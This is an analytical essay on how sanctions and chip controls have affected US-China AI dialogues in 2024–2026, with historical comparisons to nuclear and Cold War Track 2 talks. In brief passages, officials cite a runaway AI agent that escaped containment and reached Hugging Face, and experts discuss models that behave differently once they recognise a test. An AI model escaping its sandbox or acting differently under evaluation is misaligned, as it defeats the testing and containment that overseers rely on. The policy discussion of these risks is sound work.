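*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compared the separate accounts that the governments published the next day. National Security Council spokesperson Adrienne Watson called the talks "candid and constructive" but gave no examples of the Chinese misuse of AI that the American delegation had raised. Washington wanted to keep communication open as part of managing competition responsibly.

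China's foreign ministry also called the exchange constructive and agreed that AI brought opportunities and risks. But it said Beijing had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. Beijing had already criticised the chip controls, and Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI the previous August. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance, which could have reduced American influence.

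The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement, as China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) had predicted. The same article mentions months of preparation, which seems to conflict with Hass's complaint that nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork. Perhaps officials had prepared the meeting but not an agreement for it to produce.

The Geneva meeting is the clearest case of restrictions being raised in an AI dialogue. They took up part of the meeting and most of China's public criticism afterwards, but they did not prevent the talks, since Beijing had agreed to talk only weeks after the October 2023 controls. When the Brookings and CISS teams met in Bali a month after Geneva, they devoted a session to the official dialogue. According to CISS, the experts wanted that dialogue to focus on shared concerns and include more technical exchange. CISS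 did not mention any argument over chips, though a host might well leave one out of a public notice.

The two governments then held no further formal AI talks for two years, as Xiao noted in September 2026. They did reach the Lima agreement, and Sun reports that after Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, both sides promised to continue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. According to aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue*, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences used an appearance at Davos in January 2026 to call for a revival of the official dialogue. The two presidents agreed to one in May.

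Sanctions may have contributed to the gap in official talks, given how strongly Beijing protested in Geneva, and so may the American election and the change of administration. Brookings and CISS held five rounds between the Geneva meeting and the Beijing summit, which looks like private talks taking the place of official ones. The lack of official talks can't have been the original reason for the faster pace, though, because the pace had already picked up with the rounds in Milan and Munich, before Geneva.

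### Why the dates cannot settle the cause

There were only 14 rounds and two long delays, so a coincidence could easily look like a pattern. The 2025 listings also came at the same time as tariffs, rare-earth controls and a change of government in Washington, any of which could have made it harder to set a date.

Rapid progress in AI also makes the record harder to interpret, because it gave Washington a reason to restrict chips and experts a reason to meet. Talks and sanctions could therefore increase together even if every new sanction did the talks some harm. Without the sanctions, the teams might have met three or four times a year, or attracted Chinese engineers who never came.

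Four of the 14 rounds took place in Munich in February, around the time of the annual security conference, when many participants would probably have been in town anyway. Such rounds are easier to hold in a bad year than ones that require a separate trip. Meetings planned for other months, including any that the hosts postponed between February and November 2025, would be a better test of whether tensions disrupt the talks. Brookings and CISS would know which dates they first proposed, who declined and what reasons those people gave.

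## Sanctions and AI talks in the same months of 2026

When Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to resume official talks on AI. Over the next six months, their governments blacklisted each other's companies and quarrelled over stolen technology, yet senior officials kept meeting about AI. The restrictions and meetings came within weeks of each other, sometimes within days, and both governments publicly explained their actions. This makes 2026 an unusually good case for studying how new sanctions affect an AI dialogue, although these were official (Track 1) talks, and private experts work under different pressures.

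| Date in 2026 | New restriction or threat | Step in the official talks |
|---|---|---|
| May | – | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to AI talks |
| June | Pentagon adds Alibaba and Baidu to the 1260H list; China restricts 56 US companies | – |
| July | US officials threaten sanctions over distillation | – |
| 9 September | China threatens countermeasures | – |
| 20 September | – | Treasury secretary and Chinese vice-premier discuss AI in New York |
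| 23–25 September | – | Xi's state visit produces an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19–21 October | US sanctions five Chinese entities; order to stop federal civilian agencies using Chinese AI | – |
| 16 November | US tightens limits on Chinese access to AI chips | – |
| 19 November | – | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Blacklists in June

In early June the Pentagon added several Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its 1260H list. Baidu called the suggestion of military links "totally baseless". The Chinese Commerce Ministry complained that the listings went against what the presidents had agreed in May, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants* (2026). On 22 June the ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including drone makers and rare-earth miners. The finance ministry imposed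 a procurement ban on 46 others the same day.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the export ban would be "quite symbolic", because the ten companies were not going to do business in China anyway. Beijing had picked a response that showed anger with little loss of trade, and it did not disrupt the planned AI talks.

The listing of Alibaba may matter more to unofficial talks, because Fu Hongyu of the company's research institute had joined the CISS podcast on Track 2 in May. Fu can still legally meet Americans, but an American laboratory might now hesitate to share a panel with Fu. If people stay away because they fear for their careers, fewer Alibaba and Baidu employees should have attended meetings after June than before.

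### The argument over distillation

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) replied on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and were a form of "AI hegemonism". It pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models themselves. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes in the introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies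 had distilled American models, yet also argued that companies in both countries do it all the time.

The ministry ended its July reply by saying it hoped for more dialogue on AI. It responded similarly on 9 September to new American accusations of "industrial-scale" distillation, though this time it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It also noted that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue and offered "constructive and professional discussions", as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, the two governments discussed AI in New York.

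The cycle of retaliation that Xiao Qian had feared on 3 September did not derail the talks, partly because the two sides were still only exchanging threats. On 9 September the ministry warned Washington of the consequences if it imposed sanctions over distillation, so Washington had evidently not yet imposed them. It may have been waiting until after Xi's visit, as it had delayed measures against China in 2023. If so, the approaching talks were delaying the sanctions, and the calm before the New York meeting is little evidence of how sanctions would have affected the talks.

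### New York and the state visit

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". He presented the idea as a means of communication rather than a treaty. Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese account listed AI among the subjects but did not address Bessent's proposal.

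Greer said that the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. Stanciuc notes that Beijing had wanted to reopen that subject more consistently than any other. Chinese officials had used the only previous official AI meeting, in Geneva in 2024, to protest against American restrictions. The officials in New York had less need to do so because they were also negotiating about trade and could complain in those talks. He Lifeng did so on 6 November, expressing serious concern about recent American restrictions in a video call on trade with Bessent and Greer. The Chinese financial news service Yicai reports that the call ended with an agreement to keep using the trade mechanism.

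After the New York meeting, Bessent told CNBC that he wanted a shared understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and non-state attackers. He brought up the runaway OpenAI agent that had reached Hugging Face, an incident that had also worried Xiao, and blamed OpenAI's management for it. He said officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. The Hong Kong Economic Journal covered the interview in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

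Xi then came to Washington. On 25 September, at the end of the visit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as having produced no formal agreement on AI, though it noted the plan for an incident line. But that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese announcement called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

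Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet did not define an incident. An agent breaking into another country's computers would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether a government should report an accident it contained at home or one a company hid from it. Washington could even try to use the channel to complain about distillation.

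The American side also limited the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported it but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An alert channel fits these limits, since a government can warn a rival without slowing its own companies.

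### Sanctions in October

Less than four weeks after Xi left Washington, the US government announced two measures against Chinese AI. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A jury had convicted Ding in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI infrastructure. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account.

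The five include Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded in 2023, and MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor that runs a programme for start-ups. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The other three are two MiraclePlus investment funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. None of the five hosts any of the main unofficial series of talks.

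The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The Treasury put the five on its "Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List", where the measures can be as harsh as those on the main blacklist of specially designated nationals. *October 19, 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Mr. Sanctions, reproduces one fund's entry, which blocks all the fund's property and forbids all transactions with it except importing goods. An American organiser could not, for example, accept sponsorship from that fund.

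These sanctions were different from the ones Bessent had threatened in July. Ding's case was about stolen documents, and a jury had already decided it. Washington imposed the sanctions under a law that requires them in such cases, which may have made it easier for Beijing to treat them as a separate irritation.

By 21 October Washington had taken a second, broader measure, ordering its federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. That day the Chinese Commerce Ministry condemned the order as a misuse of national security to suppress Chinese enterprises, and called the trade-secret sanctions "malicious". In a single sentence, it demanded that Washington revoke the restrictions and hoped that the United States would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism" (Li, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*).

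The ministry's closing request for dialogue is only weak evidence that the October measures did no immediate harm. The ministry did not hint that the November round was in danger, but it had closed its July statement in a similar way, and a request for dialogue requires no concession. The request also let Beijing argue that Washington would be inconsistent if it set up a dialogue with Chinese officials and then punished Chinese companies. A China Daily editorial of 12 November made this argument openly. It described American appeals for AI cooperation as contradictory while Washington was restricting high-technology exports to China, though it also supported more dialogue. Better evidence is that officials kept talking. He Lifeng took the video call on 6 November, and the presidents met on 19 November.

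### What the Brookings panel hoped for

Brookings held a public discussion on 6 October, between the state visit and the new sanctions. China Daily reported the views of three American experts, who all had modest hopes for the official dialogue.

Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing". The two governments would start by sharing limited information about a few incidents, including some already public, and share more over time, instead of first negotiating exactly what each must disclose. Sharing public information raises few legal or security problems, but alerts are least needed for incidents that are already public.

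Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought the best near-term result would be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He argued that technical exchanges could make AI safer in both countries without binding either one. His examples were exchanges on methods for assessing the risk of losing control of a model, and for testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test. He also wanted engineers to compare how they build "sandboxes", the closed environments that are supposed to contain a model during testing, because the Hugging Face incident had shown why this matters.

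James Lewis was more doubtful and preferred standards and guidelines to arms control, but sanctions were not among his reasons. China Daily, a state newspaper with good reason to print complaints about American restrictions, reports none from any of the three.

Sheehan hoped the November round would lead to a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan considered both feasible.

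### November in Shenzhen

Bessent described the government's plans on 10 November in New York, at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also runs the unofficial talks on the digital economy. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner, according to Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Bessent said that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He also warned both countries to have no illusions about their differences, according to a Straits Times report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

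Six days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The new licence rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Washington clearly did not follow Xiao's advice about timing.

The meeting went ahead and lasted an hour. The two presidents were warm in public. Xi took the rare step of meeting Trump at the airport, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug and hand-holding. Jensen Huang had just resigned as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, but Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the scandal.

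It is less certain what Trump and Xi agreed on AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and for AI that always remains under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026, reproduced from Xinhua). That account mentions no military agreement. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

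Bessent's two phrases also describe different promises. Ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break a rule requiring human involvement in every military decision, but probably not a rule about major military actions. Either promise would go further than the 2024 Lima agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a military would need to know which one applied in order to follow it.

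It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate session. Bessent's interview and the Chinese account describe the presidents' meeting, but neither names delegations to an AI dialogue or lists any results from one. Brookings scheduled an online discussion for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on the two countries' progress with the dialogue and the incident channel, so its organisers evidently thought the process was continuing. Officials may have discussed AI on the sidelines of the summit without calling it a round. It is still unclear whether the talks will meet Sheehan's standard of a structured dialogue that keeps going.

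### Whether trade kept the talks alive

The simplest interpretation of these months is that both governments now tolerate sanctions well enough to talk about AI in spite of them. A less flattering interpretation is that the talks may have continued because they were part of a trade negotiation that neither government could risk abandoning.

The officials involved fit this second interpretation well, since Bessent, Greer, He and Li are trade and finance negotiators. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a Commerce Ministry spokesman said on 24 September that He and Bessent had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during its eighth round. Both governments then called the November meeting the "next" one, so they apparently counted the New York conversation as the start of the AI dialogue.

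Unfinished trade negotiations also gave both governments a strong reason not to walk out over a sanction. As of September, the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls were both due to end on 10 November. The presidents extended the truce, but only to 10 January 2027, and agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. They also set up a Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November, three days before the new chip rule. The details of the tariff cuts and the future of the truce were left to another Trump-Xi meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and he wanted China to buy more from American farmers.

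This could explain why Washington felt able to tighten chip controls three days before a summit. The Americans knew that Beijing had more to gain from the truce than from a protest.

However, the trade interpretation is weaker at explaining why the officials discussed runaway agents and incident alerts, which are odd subjects to choose if the real purpose is a tariff cut. If Beijing had come to the AI talks to bargain over technology, it would probably have insisted on discussing chips, but it accepted an agenda without them. It may also want American chips less than it did. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China could buy with a licence, had attracted few Chinese orders. He had an interest in saying so, because weak demand makes the controls look harmless to diplomacy, but if he was right, the hope of getting chips cannot have been what kept Beijing talking.

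Still, a subject unrelated to trade can be useful in a bargain. Washington proposed the incident channel on 20 September, and Beijing accepted it within a week, while the two sides were also discussing the truce. Beijing may have accepted as a favour to the Americans that required little of it. George Chen told Ng in Shenzhen that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that starting with the easy subjects could build trust. On that view, the trade deals help the AI talks without any explicit exchange.

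Trade bargaining probably better explains why the officials kept meeting, while fear of AI accidents better explains why they used some of the time to discuss incidents. The two explanations will be easier to separate after 10 January. If the truce lapses and the AI dialogue continues, the trade explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. If both collapse together, the tolerance of sanctions in 2026 will appear to have depended on the truce.

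Unofficial (Track 2) talks have no tariff deal to protect them, so the survival of official (Track 1) talks under sanctions in 2026 is poor evidence that Track 2 would survive the same pressure on its own. The video meeting between CISS and Carnegie in April 2025 is better evidence, because no truce was in effect at the time.

### Unofficial contact in the same months

Some unofficial contact continued between the blacklists and the summit. By the time of the Brookings podcast on 1 July, shortly after the June listings, Xiao and R. David Edelman had appeared together at a United Nations conference in Geneva. In August, a few weeks after the threat of sanctions over distillation, the Asia Society took part in the Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing that MLex reported. Chinese agencies also attended, so Beijing had not told its officials to stay away from Americans.

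The August meeting is the most useful of these as evidence because officials needed permission to attend. If Beijing had wanted to punish Washington by closing unofficial channels, a meeting in its own capital would have been the easiest to cancel. But we can infer little about closed discussions of nuclear weapons or AI accidents from a single meeting that also dealt with trade, and even less from the two Brookings events in the autumn, which were public.

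The talks between the Brookings and CISS teams are a better test. The teams last met in Munich in February, and at their average pace, their fifteenth round would have been due around August. Who attended would matter more than whether the round was late. A guest from Alibaba or Baidu, or an agenda with more time for complaints about sanctions, would reveal effects that the official summits could not.

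Official talks can help private ones. They probably give Chinese scholars the "green light" that Chan valued. Treasury Secretary Bessent's announcement of the government's plans in November had a similar effect in the United States, because he made it at a dinner given by an organiser of Track 2 talks. The official talks also leave questions for private experts to work on, since officials have not said what counts as an incident, which military actions are major or what human involvement requires. Private experts have worked on similar questions for years and could prepare answers to all three before the next meeting.

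Official talks could also displace private ones. Now that the governments have an AI dialogue, donors may decide that private talks are no longer needed, and busy experts may prefer to advise their governments directly. Government testing bodies could take over the technical exchanges Sheehan proposes, or officials could leave them to scientists who can speak more freely.

The private teams may also know the wrong officials. The Brookings and CISS teams have their best contacts in defence and foreign policy, but in 2026 the US Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade took charge of the AI dialogue. A confidential memo to the Pentagon or the Chinese foreign ministry may still reach those now in charge, but officials there would have to pass it on. The National Committee's digital economy group, which has spent years discussing tariffs and chips alongside AI, may now be closer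 to the decision-makers.

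## Evidence from nuclear and military talks

The AI talks with good public records have all continued, so they are a poor guide to what ends such talks. Nuclear and military talks between China and the United States go back further, and several of them stopped.

### Fifteen years of nuclear dialogue

From 2004 to 2019, Chinese and American experts met once or twice a year to discuss nuclear weapons. Serving officers and officials took part in this Track 1.5 series. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) collects accounts of it from two American and two Chinese participants. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) spent about $5 million on the series. Half of the 22 meetings took place in Beijing, where the Americans could also see senior generals and diplomats, and half in Hawaii, where the discussions were less formal.

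At first the participants often recited official positions everyone already knew. They became more open over time. In 2008 the Americans saw Chinese experts disagree about whether to keep China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Starting in 2009, the Beijing meetings grew from fewer than 30 people to more than 80, and officers from the force that operates China's nuclear missiles began to attend.

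This growth followed the failure of an official channel. The two defence ministries held a seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon in April 2008, but later that year China postponed the next one because of an American arms sale to Taiwan. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who sits on the academic committee of CISS, recalls that the unofficial meetings offered a ready alternative. She also credits President Obama's interest in disarmament, so the lack of official talks was probably only one reason for the growth.

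According to Roberts, the limits of the unofficial talks were visible as early as 2009. The experts had compiled a long list of mistaken beliefs that each country held about the other, but their leaders showed little interest in correcting them. The Obama administration then invited Beijing to official talks on "strategic stability", which roughly means that neither country has a reason to strike first or start an arms race. The Chinese experts apparently all advised their leaders to accept, but the Communist Party rejected their advice. The unofficial talks continued even though they had failed to persuade the leaders, and Roberts does not blame sanctions for that failure.

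The discussions also got worse. In the later years, Chinese participants repeated arguments about arms control that they had been making since the 1990s, and complained more about American intentions. New members needed the basics explained to them, which made some sessions repetitive.

DTRA withdrew its support in 2019, and Washington formally ended the series in March 2020. Fewer senior Chinese officers were coming, and the Americans thought they were learning less from each meeting. They were also frustrated that Beijing still refused official nuclear talks. Washington had warned that it would not accept the unofficial series as a permanent substitute, and officials decided it had to act on that warning. DTRA also wanted the money for dialogues with American allies and partners.

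### What part sanctions played

Roberts does not list sanctions among the reasons for ending the series, but both Chinese contributors mention them. Yao writes that the Chinese side postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting "on the argument that" new American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head required it. It is unclear from her wording whether she believed this argument. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua, complains about sanctions on organisations that had traditionally taken part.

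Yao and Li Bin also describe trouble with US visas and harassment at the American border. Yao says these experiences made Chinese participants worried about their personal security and less keen to come. Yao's account is more specific than anything participants in the AI talks have said publicly about people being discouraged from attending, but it concerns border officials more than sanctions.

Sanctions can't account for the whole decline. The Beijing meeting last took place in 2017, before the new sanctions, and the Americans complained that the Chinese organiser had since then been slow to answer their calls for another round. The Hawaii meeting went ahead in June 2019, after the sanctions.

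Sanctions may still have done indirect damage. One reason Washington gave for ending the series was the lack of a new round in Beijing. If China's explanation for the 2018 postponement was sincere, Washington ended the talks partly because of a delay that its own sanctions had caused. The main reason was probably American impatience for official talks, and sanctions and border problems probably made an already weak series easier to end.

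Unofficial contact on nuclear weapons continued under other hosts. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* (Kulacki, 2024) describes a Track 2 meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 at which many participants knew each other from earlier talks. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons laboratory who had briefed the Americans in the old series, led the Chinese team. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) reports on another Track 2 meeting in July 2025, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences organised with Harvard and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The American team briefed State Department officials afterwards. Because these were Track 2 meetings, they did not replace the regular contact with serving Chinese officers that the Pentagon had paid for.

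### The case of Li Shangfu

Yao does not name the leader of the equipment department, who was almost certainly General Li Shangfu. The United States sanctioned Li in 2018 for his part in a 2017 purchase of Russian weapons. He became China's defence minister in March 2023.

That May, Beijing declined an American request for Li to meet Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, at a security conference in Singapore, and the two only shook hands. Beijing had already said several times that they would not meet while Li was under sanctions, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Biden refuses to lift sanctions on Chinese defense minister*. Yang Tao, a Chinese foreign ministry official, later called the sanctions "one of the reasons" the two militaries could not hold exchanges, and asked Washington to remove them first. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel at Tsinghua, compared the sanctions to "a tiger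 that blocks the path". Inquirer's *The China-US military chill* (2023) reports that some Chinese analysts thought they also ruled out talks with officers above or below Li.

The Americans replied that the sanctions did not prohibit a meeting, so there was no need to lift them. Responsible Statecraft's columnist thought this missed the point, because Beijing wanted Washington to treat it as an equal and found sanctions on one of its ministers demeaning even if they allowed a meeting.

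There is also good evidence that the listing was at least partly a pretext. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, cites reports that Austin had failed three times to arrange talks with Xu Qiliang, a more senior Chinese general, two years before Li became minister. Chinese media complained that Austin had broken protocol by not asking for the defence minister at the time, Wei Fenghe. According to an American official, by June 2023 China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks with the Pentagon since 2021, and nearly ten more for lower-level contact.

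Li also wanted the United States to reduce its patrols near China and stop selling arms to Taiwan, which Washington was not going to do. Beijing had appointed him knowing he was under sanctions. And it kept open the contacts it wanted. In the same month as the handshake, senior Chinese military intelligence officials attended a secret meeting in Singapore with the US director of national intelligence and other spy chiefs.

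Even as a pretext, the sanctions listing could matter. It gave officials who opposed talks a respectable reason to refuse, and it made talks harder for those who wanted them, because a minister who met Austin while under American sanctions would have looked weak. Li lost his post in October 2023, Biden and Xi agreed in November to restore military contacts, and Austin met Li's successor in Singapore the following May. Li's removal ended the obstacle without Washington lifting the sanctions, but the two presidents had also just decided to improve relations, so the meeting doesn't show how much the listing had mattered.

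Private talks are less vulnerable to this problem because their hosts can replace almost any guest. AI talks would face an equivalent problem if the United States sanctioned a co-chair such as Fu Ying, or CISS itself.

### Suspensions over Taiwan

Beijing's best-known suspensions of recent years were a response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, when she was speaker of the US House of Representatives. Beijing cancelled planned talks between regional commanders, regular meetings on defence policy and consultations on safety at sea. Washington's first broad chip controls cannot have been the cause, because they came two months later.

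In July 2024, China suspended official consultations on nuclear arms control. Reuters described this as a protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. Kulacki, who works on East Asian security for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks China had other grievances too. The foreign ministry's spokesman had also referred to other American behaviour that damaged mutual trust, and Kulacki takes this to mean tariffs, limits on technology and investment, and military activity near China. That is a reasonable guess, but the spokesman named no grievance other than Taiwan.

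The suspension did not extend to AI. Brookings and CISS met in Venice less than three months later, and in November Xi endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. Beijing was evidently selective, closing the channel in which Washington was pressing for information about China's growing arsenal.

Both governments have stopped talks before. Haenle recalls that Beijing suspended crisis channels during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade, and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Washington ended exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories in 1998 over allegations of Chinese spying. Military incidents, disputes over Taiwan and espionage have a much longer record of stopping talks than technology restrictions, but those restrictions are also much newer.

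In 2024 the spokesman called mutual trust a "necessary condition" for the consultations, which fits Xiao Qian's view that Chinese diplomacy treats trust as a precondition for formal cooperation. The nuclear series is a better test of her view. American participants argued that small cooperative steps between working-level experts would build confidence higher up. The Chinese replied that confidence has to come from the top, and that without it such steps could backfire. They cited the laboratory exchanges, which had ended in accusations of spying. Their caution therefore came from experience with Washington more than from any national tradition.

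Kulacki also suggests that unofficial talks may make official ones less likely. After the Shanghai meeting of March 2024, a Chinese expert with long experience of such talks said he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Senior officials received a summary of the Chinese experts' opinions, and Kulacki considers it highly likely that these opinions influenced the decision to suspend the official consultations. The summary is unpublished, but if he is right, the unofficial talks helped persuade the government that the official ones were not worth continuing.

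### The Chinese military's refusals to discuss AI

Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, disclosed in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* in 2022 that the Pentagon had twice tried to put AI on the agenda of talks with the Chinese military while he worked there. The Chinese military refused both times. In those years, prominent Chinese figures, including Fu Ying and Zhou Bo, were publicly calling for cooperation on AI.

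Gregory Allen's explanation is that China had little to gain. Its calls for dialogue were already earning it good publicity, and the Americans published a great deal about their military AI policies without asking for anything in return. He does not mention sanctions, but they may have played some part. As a former Pentagon official, he had reason to blame Beijing, and he does not report the Chinese military's stated reason.

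The refusals make the early Brookings and CISS meetings look more useful, because Chinese and American experts were discussing military AI there while the Chinese military would not discuss it with the Pentagon. But the refusals also suggest that such discussions have limited influence. The Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party, not the government, and Gregory Allen doubts that the foreign ministry can speak for it with authority. A Chinese team that briefs diplomats may therefore have little effect on the people who buy and test weapons.

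### The Dartmouth Conferences

Americans and Soviets kept up a similar unofficial dialogue for much of the Cold War. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and anti-nuclear campaigner, started the Dartmouth Conferences in 1960 and held the first at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) reports that ten Soviet guests, including a composer, a film director and a Baptist leader, spent a week in private discussions with prominent Americans. The Ford Foundation paid for the meeting, and the organisers consulted the State Department on their plans.

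Alice Bobroshova was an interpreter who had worked for the Soviet Peace Committee, the official body that organised the Soviet delegation to the Dartmouth conference. She recalled that the decision to take part went to the Communist Party's Central Committee and perhaps to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and that nobody expected him to agree (Spencer, 1994, *Alice Bobroshova (Dartmouth), 1994*). When the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, she and her colleagues thought the conference would not happen. In Washington, however, the incident helped the conference gain support. George Sherry, another interpreter, said that President Eisenhower gave it his blessing because he was worried that the two countries were hardly communicating (Spencer, 1992, *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group), 1992*).

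The third conference took place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. But after the fourth, in 1964, the participants did not meet again until 1969, even though the conferences had private funding and early support from both leaders. Bobroshova attributed the gap to the Vietnam War.

Relations collapsed again when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Washington suspended official cultural and educational exchanges. The Hoover Institution's *The End of Détente and the Reformulation of American Strategy* criticises the suspension for cutting one of the few links to Soviet intellectuals. The Dartmouth conferences continued, but the full conferences became less frequent. They took place about every 16 months on average from 1971 to 1979, and the next two each came after a gap of about 30 months. A smaller meeting in Italy in 1980 partly filled the first gap.

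The 1981 conference asked what had happened to détente, the earlier easing of tension, and set up smaller groups on arms control and regional conflicts. Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat who co-chaired the regional conflicts group, said that it met every six months (Spencer, 1992, *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992*). Some participants therefore saw each other more often in the worst years of the 1980s than they had in the 1970s, which a count of the full conferences alone would not show.

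Senior Soviet figures still came to talks with Americans when relations were tense. In May 1984, the month Moscow announced a boycott of the Los Angeles Olympics, a Soviet deputy finance minister led a 12-member delegation to the United States, according to the student newspaper report *Professor Helps Lead U.S.-Soviet Talks*. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the Central Committee, was also there.

Bobroshova said that throughout the conferences the Soviet participants could not call their government wrong, though they listened calmly to American criticism and sometimes conceded small points. *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015), an essay by a historian of the series, reports that Alexander Haig used the conferences as a back channel when he was secretary of state, and that his successor, George Shultz, drew on what they revealed about Soviet attitudes in 1984. Saunders warned that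 it is very hard to prove that such talks made a difference at a particular moment.

In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States imposed sanctions and pulled out of a joint commission that had handled routine official contacts. Dartmouth's organisers revived the full conferences that same year, after a 24-year break. The Kettering Foundation, an Ohio research body that had supported Dartmouth since about 1970, paid for the American team, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Russian citizens’ diplomacy, with a side of skeet-shooting*. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *International Institute for Sustained Dialogue* lists three further grants to a Dartmouth task force between 2009 and 2014.

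The conference was still meeting in 2018, when former congressman Dan Glickman asked its participants why American and Russian legislators no longer held talks of their own. He suggested that sanctions and distrust over election interference might be reasons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amid growing tensions with Russia, a push for meaningful dialogue*. He was guessing, but sanctions may well discourage serving politicians more than private citizens.

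### Why some series lasted

| Series | American funder or host | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges between US and Chinese nuclear laboratories | US government | Washington stopped them in 1998 |
| US-China arms control conference in Monterey | State Department | Ran from 1998 to 2016 |
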